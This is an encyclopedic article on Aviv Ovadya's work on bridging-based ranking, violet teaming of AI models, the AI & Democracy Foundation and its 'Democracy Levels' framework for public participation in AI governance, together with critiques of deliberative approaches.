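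The best-known application is Community Notes on X, which was still called Twitter when they wrote. Volunteers write notes on posts that may be misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. The software treats each rating as a sum of several parts, including how generous the rater is in general, how well the note fits the rater's viewpoint, and how helpful the note is apart from that. If only one side likes a note, its high ratings come mostly from the second part, which does not count towards its score.

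Ovadya and Thorburn counted Community Notes as a success and credited it with speeding up the adoption of bridging. On Twitter, approval across viewpoints also seemed to correlate with good information. This evidence is encouraging, but it dates from early 2023 and concerns a narrow task. Judging whether a short factual note is helpful is easier than ranking a whole feed, and a helpful note does not necessarily make political opponents trust each other more. Facebook had experimented with signals closer to the full idea of bridging, according to internal documents released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, but Ovadya and Thorburn reported no results from those tests.

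They acknowledged that bridging may favour bland material. A cat video that 80 percent of both groups like would rank above posts A and B under either rule without improving political debate. Bridging can also favour prejudiced material, because people on the left and right may share a prejudice against the same minority. A platform would therefore need other standards, and someone would have to choose them.

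Critics also object to the goal. Some groups deny other people's basic rights, and it is not obvious that anyone should build bridges to them. Bitter conflict has sometimes driven social change, so a system that calms it could protect an unjust status quo. People who accept the goal may still disagree about how to measure it. Ovadya and Thorburn cited a study in which one intervention made people less hostile to the other party but more supportive of political violence.

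A platform that gives up some engagement to use bridging may also lose users to a rival that doesn't, at least in the short term, and anyone with enough fake accounts could try to imitate approval from both sides. Ovadya and Thorburn replied that engagement-based ranking also influences billions of people and has rarely faced the same scrutiny. That is a good argument for testing bridging, but it doesn't settle who should decide to use it. Ovadya proposed that an assembly make that decision.

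### GPT-4 and violet teaming

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, in March 2023. The acknowledgements in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) name Ovadya among the outside experts who tested the company's models early in development. The report does not specify what he tested, and it notes that taking part was not an endorsement of OpenAI's plans. He also appears among the testers in OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), which covers the version of the model that accepts images.

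In this kind of testing, called *red teaming*, testers attack a system to find its faults, and a *blue team* defends it and repairs the damage. Ovadya told Marketplace that this approach was too narrow for GPT-4, because the model could also harm things outside itself, such as public institutions and people's trust in what they read. He proposed *violet teaming*, which would use the new technology to protect those things as well, as far as possible before the public gets it.

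If a red team discovers that a model writes convincing scam messages, the blue team might train the model to refuse such requests. A violet team would also use the model to build a filter that recognises scams, regardless of which software produced them, and help email providers install it. This resembles the selective release that Ovadya and Whittlestone had described four years earlier, in which people who build defences get early access.

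Ovadya offered the plan as a second-best option. Many people wanted AI companies to slow down, but he thought the companies lacked the economic incentives to do so. But violet teaming has the same problem, because a company that waits for others to build defences bears the cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

Ovadya then discussed in the interview who should control such technology. He thought that neither giving everyone access nor trusting companies to be responsible was enough. He wanted a representative sample of the people affected, potentially everyone on Earth, to decide what limits to set, and to decide quickly enough to keep up with technological change.

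*Democratising AI*, by Seger and colleagues, made a related distinction that year between democratic control over decisions about AI and the aims companies often mean when they talk about "democratising" it: letting more people use it, help to develop it or share in the profits. Democratic control can conflict with those aims, because an informed public might choose to restrict access to a dangerous system. Ovadya drafted most of the part on how such control could work.

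## The AI &amp; Democracy Foundation, 2023 to 2026

### "Reimagining Democracy for AI"

In his 2023 Journal of Democracy essay, *Reimagining Democracy for AI*, Ovadya returned to the question of who should control AI. He argued that democracies and the international order rest on assumptions that fail once machines can imitate what people say and do, and that AI was advancing far faster than societies' ability to make decisions about it.

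He saw two ways this could end badly. In *autocratic centralization*, a few companies or authoritarian governments control the most powerful systems. In *ungovernable decentralization*, anyone can use them without limits, and some people cause irreversible harm. Avoiding one outcome can make the other more likely. Open release weakens corporate control, for example, but people had already stripped the safeguards from some of the most powerful open models.

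Ovadya proposed investing quickly in representative deliberation and adapting it to AI. Between 40 and 800 people would take part, often for 40 hours or more. AI would translate, summarise evidence and suggest statements that a divided group might accept. Independent organisations would run the process for a company or government, an arrangement he called "democracy-as-a-service". A company such as OpenAI or Google could hold a deliberation every quarter to update the principles its models follow, and the United Nations could convene others to seek global agreement on subjects such as biosecurity.

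He did not present these innovations as complete solutions, and he expected trouble persuading authoritarian governments to take part. He thought China might be open to the idea, because parts of the country had already run such deliberations, which do not directly threaten its leaders. But a process that autocrats accept because it leaves their power intact will do little to prevent autocratic centralization.

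### The organisation, its people and its money

The essay also suggested a fund for democratic innovation, but the AI & Democracy Foundation works mainly as an adviser and coordinator. It is the operating name of Thoughtful Tech Project Inc, the nonprofit behind Ovadya's earlier Thoughtful Technology Project. Impala, a database of US charities, dates the corporation to 2020, although Ovadya was already publishing under the project's name in 2019.

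The new name was in use by October 2023, when the Journal of Democracy's author note called Ovadya "a founder" of the foundation. An undated DemocracyNext biography describes the foundation as "soon to be launched", and its directory entry in the Civic Tech Field Guide, *AI & Democracy Foundation* (2024), is dated September 13, 2024. The public launch therefore probably fell between October 2023 and September 2024.

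Ovadya, Robin Whitmore, Evan Shapiro and Alex Feerst make up the foundation's board. The team list has eleven names, including Ovadya's, but several members also work elsewhere. Andrew Konya is chief scientist of Remesh, a company that makes software for large group discussions. Kyle Redman, the foundation's "Democracy Lead", also works for a European federation. He has designed and managed more than 30 deliberative processes, according to DemocracyNext's *Kyle Redman*. Luke Thorburn, Ovadya's co-author on bridging, is a research fellow.

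Impala puts the foundation's 2024 revenue at about $1 million, nearly all of it from a single grant, and its spending at about $207,000.

The foundation's mission is to make trustworthy democratic processes available, and give them real power, when societies face critical decisions. It divides its work into three parts. *Strategy* means identifying what existing democratic systems lack. *Capacity-building* increases the "supply" of better processes, for example by giving researchers access to deliberation software and bringing experienced facilitators together to share methods. *Adoption* increases the "demand" for them from governments and companies.

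Two of the projects under adoption belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the British research agency ARIA, according to the AI & Democracy Foundation's *Adoption*. The programme aims to use mathematical proof to check whether AI systems meet a formal specification of safe behaviour written by engineers. A proof cannot show that the specification is acceptable to the people it affects, so in one project the foundation is designing deliberations to help define it. The other project explores how to build democratic accountability into the governance of AI companies.

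ARIA set aside £3.4 million in its *Safeguarded AI* programme for research on how the technology should fit into society, and is funding six teams in this area. The AI & Democracy Foundation's projects appear to be part of this research, but the foundation does not state the size of its grant.

### Writing AI guidelines through collective dialogues

Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tested a fast and cheap form of deliberation in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. They asked Americans how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and wars and conflicts. Konya built the tools, he and two others designed and tested the process, and Ovadya advised them. The work was part of an OpenAI grant programme, *Democratic inputs to AI*, which Ovadya also advised.

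Each run had five steps:

1. A group of 250 to 300 people, selected to match the US population, learns about the issue on Remesh and answers open questions in writing. Each person votes on a sample of the other answers, and software estimates how that person would have voted on the rest.
2. The software selects the answers with the most support across demographic groups. GPT-4 turns them into draft clauses, and the organisers choose which to keep.
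3. Experts, such as doctors or UN staff, point out errors and gaps, and the organisers revise the draft.
4. A second group of 250 to 300 people reviews the new draft and gives reasons for and against it. The organisers revise it again and compile the reasons that participants most agreed with.
5. A third group, of 1,000 people, reads the policy and these reasons, then votes on each clause and on the whole. GPT-4 also compares the clauses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

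The second step uses a form of bridging-based ranking that scores each answer by its lowest support in any group. For example, in a vaccine dialogue, two answers each had an estimated 55 percent support overall. One was that the AI should provide all available information and refer people to the Centers for Disease Control, but only 46 percent of people under 34 agreed. The other was that the AI should explain that there is a debate and describe the arguments. This answer ranks higher because it had at least 51 percent support in every age, religious and gender group shown.

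A third answer, that nobody should take the vaccine before proper human studies, had the same two figures, 55 and 51 percent. It doesn't answer the question of how the AI should respond. Bridging can find common ground, but it can't measure whether an answer is relevant or correct, so the process depends heavily on the experts and organisers who edit the results.

| Topic | Participants | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Lowest support in any group |
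|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

Each run took about two weeks. Konya and his co-authors compared the process with citizens' assemblies, which can take months and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Their cost figures for the runs cover only participant recruitment, not the organisers' time or the software.

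At least 72 percent of Democrats, independents and Republicans supported each policy, including the one on vaccines. That is impressive on a divisive subject, but the method favours clauses that most people can already accept. Under the least popular medical clause, which had 63 percent support, the AI would offer research on general medical questions but no diagnosis or treatment advice. This is one of the harder choices for an AI company, and the public was more divided on it than on sending people to emergency services.

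There is also little evidence of real deliberation. Support for a policy rose after participants considered its clauses one by one, but they exchanged only short texts and never spoke to one another. Konya and colleagues acknowledged that the process cannot settle a question on which no consensus exists, and that biased organisers could damage its legitimacy. They called it a proof of concept and did not report that OpenAI had committed to adopting the guidelines.

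### The Democracy Levels

In *Democracy as Approximation* (2024), Ovadya wrote that every real democracy is an imperfect version of an ideal nobody can reach. If so, it makes more sense to ask how democratic a decision is than whether it is democratic. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) proposed a scale for this in *Democratic AI is Possible*. Their *Democracy Levels* describe how much of a decision a company, government or other authority has handed over to a democratic process. The scale was partly inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving is done by the machine.

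Their example is a set of rules on how far an AI system may try to persuade people:

| Level | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes the rules alone. |
| L1 | The company asks the public for recommendations, then interprets them as it wishes. |
| L2 | The public process produces finished rules. The company adopts them unless it amends or vetoes them under a procedure or criteria fixed in advance. |
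| L3 | The public's rules bind the company, which has no veto unless a rule proves infeasible. |
| L4 | A binding process also starts automatically under certain conditions, such as the planned release of a new model. |
| L5 | Democratic bodies that check one another also decide when and how such processes take place. |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. For example, it might keep a veto over rules for releasing models (L2) while regular public processes set binding rules for how the models behave (L4). Ovadya's 2021 idea that Facebook should promise to adopt every assembly proposal with more than 70 percent support would be at L3.

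A higher level is not always better, because it can bind a company to a badly made decision. The framework therefore has thirteen *dimensions* for judging whether a process deserves the power it has. Six concern the quality of the process: whether participants represent the public, are well informed and deliberate properly, and whether the result is substantial, resistant to manipulation and clear to outsiders. Three concern the company: whether it has integrated the process into its operations, can legally and technically bind itself, and has committed to the outcome. The last four are public awareness, willingness to participate, outside accountability, and acceptance of the process as legitimate.

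A *democratic system card* records how a process performs on each dimension and the highest level of power it can be trusted with. AI developers already publish similar cards about their models.

The paper applies the scale to Anthropic's 2023 decision about which principles an AI model should follow. A roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles and voted on them. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded some principles slightly and trained a research model on the resulting list. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues place this exercise at L1, because Anthropic decided what to do with the public's principles. The exercise could have reached L2 if the company had set rules in advance for editing and rejecting the principles, and L3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

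Meta's Oversight Board shows why the framework needs the dimensions as well as the scale. The board regularly issues rulings on individual posts that bind Meta, which puts it at L4, but it was never meant to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are designed to be representative but only inform the company, so they are at L1. The framework makes it easier to notice if a company advertises the level of one process and the representativeness of the other.

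The paper proposes putting only some decisions to the public. The case for doing so is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. Such decisions include how safe a more capable model must be before its release and whether to make a major change to a model many people have come to depend on.

### The Gap Map and the DelibTech Network

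The foundation's Democratic Capabilities Gap Map (2026) builds on the system card by identifying missing capabilities, open research questions and unbuilt products for the dimensions of a good process. The Living Library's *The Democratic Capabilities Gap Map* quotes the foundation's aim of helping people decide what to "research, fund, build, and apply". Organisers who find that their process is easy to manipulate, for example, could use the map to see which tools and studies would help. The first version concentrates on representative deliberation.

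Many of the people who could fill these gaps belong to the Deliberation and Technology (DelibTech) Network, which Ovadya and Redman coordinate with two colleagues from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies. The invitation-only network began on September 23, 2025 and first met in person three weeks later, to examine what the field lacked. DemocracyNext's *DelibTech Network* lists 49 members, including assembly organisers, academics and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

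Members have recently met online every month or two, under a rule that they may repeat what they hear but not who said it. The rule makes it easier for company employees to discuss failures, but also limits what the public can learn about the companies' plans. The network has only a little seed money and is looking for more.

### Which company pilots the foundation has supported

The AI & Democracy Foundation's staff say in its *Frequently asked questions* that they have supported organisations like Meta and OpenAI in testing deliberation. Evidence from outside the foundation's website supports this claim for Ovadya himself. He advised Meta on its first pilots in 2022, and OpenAI's grant programme and the collective dialogues project in 2023. Most of this work came before the foundation's public launch.

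There is less public evidence of what the foundation itself has done for AI companies since 2024. It offers them advice, process design and help making experiments permanent, but it does not name the companies that have used these services since then. It also says it does not mainly run deliberations itself, so its contribution to a pilot may be hard for outsiders to see.

### Objections to deliberative governance of AI

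Some critics reject the aim of democratising AI, arguing that people should be free to choose how they use it and that governments should regulate the rest. Ovadya and his co-authors agree that individuals should make most decisions, but say that a user's choice does not protect other people from its effects. They also consider government action necessary but insufficient, because companies have better information and can act faster, and because AI crosses borders. This is a reasonable case for adding deliberation to regulation, but not for replacing regulation, because an assembly convened by a company lacks a government's power to force that company to obey.

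Others would leave such a technical subject to experts. The foundation replies that experts should predict what a policy will do, while the public should decide how to share its benefits and burdens. The two tasks are hard to separate in practice. To set a safety threshold for a new model, participants need to know how likely an accident is, and experts may disagree about that.

Critics have also long argued that deliberation favours confident, articulate and high-status people. Organisers try to limit this with trained facilitators, pay and childcare. Collective dialogues partly avoid it because nobody can dominate a conversation. However, equal turns may not be enough, according to experiments in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). AI agents representing simulated people held 5,947 discussions about how to divide a budget among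 four priorities. Every agent had an alias and sent one message per round.

The researchers measured influence by how closely the group's budget matched the one each simulated person wanted. If a person wanted a 40-30-20-10 split and the group chose 30-30-20-20, the match was 90 out of 100 because ten points of the budget had moved. Simulated people had more influence when their instructions told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or ask for exact amounts. Speaking later also helped, but relying on logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference. Because the participants were simulated, the results do not show how people behave in an assembly, but they do show that other advantages can remain after names are removed and turns are equalised.

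Another risk of AI mediation is that software can distort what participants mean. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) examines the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground. It drafts many group statements, predicts how each participant would rank them, and selects a winner through a simulated ranked-choice election. Participants then criticise the winner, and the system revises it. In experiments, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. The first drafts gave majority and minority views proportional weight, but the revised ones gave minority views too much weight.

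Tessler and colleagues recommend an explicit rule for counting the predicted votes, so that people can see and change how much weight a minority receives. They also recommend tools to check what the model is doing. The rule would make the count transparent, but the predictions could still be wrong. Ovadya accepted in 2023 that using AI to govern AI calls for caution, but thought it might be necessary for governance to keep up.

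People seem willing to accept some help from AI, but most would rather speak for themselves. Anthis and colleagues asked 746 people to compare three ways of influencing a budget: joining a discussion with AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, or giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy. Most preferred joining the discussion. Sending an agent came second, with satisfaction 68 percent of the way from the single AI to joining the discussion. None of the options was a discussion with other people, so the study can't show whether AI is a good substitute for one.

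The hardest objection to answer is that companies don't have to give up any power. The 2025 paper places two AI exercises on the scale, Anthropic's and Meta's, and both are at L1, where the company can ignore the result. Ovadya and his co-authors argue that sharing power can still be in a company's interest, because it can settle disputes that leave managers unable to act and may do less damage than new regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. Most of these incentives are weak if a company does not expect governments or customers to punish it.

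More recently, in *Who do you work with and how do you work with them?* (2026), the AI & Democracy Foundation's staff say they want AI companies to develop "irrevocable governance commitments" under which high-stakes decisions would trigger public participation. These commitments would correspond to L4 if the public's decisions were binding. A company would have to make such a commitment before it knew which decisions it was giving up, and the foundation has not yet named a company that has done so.
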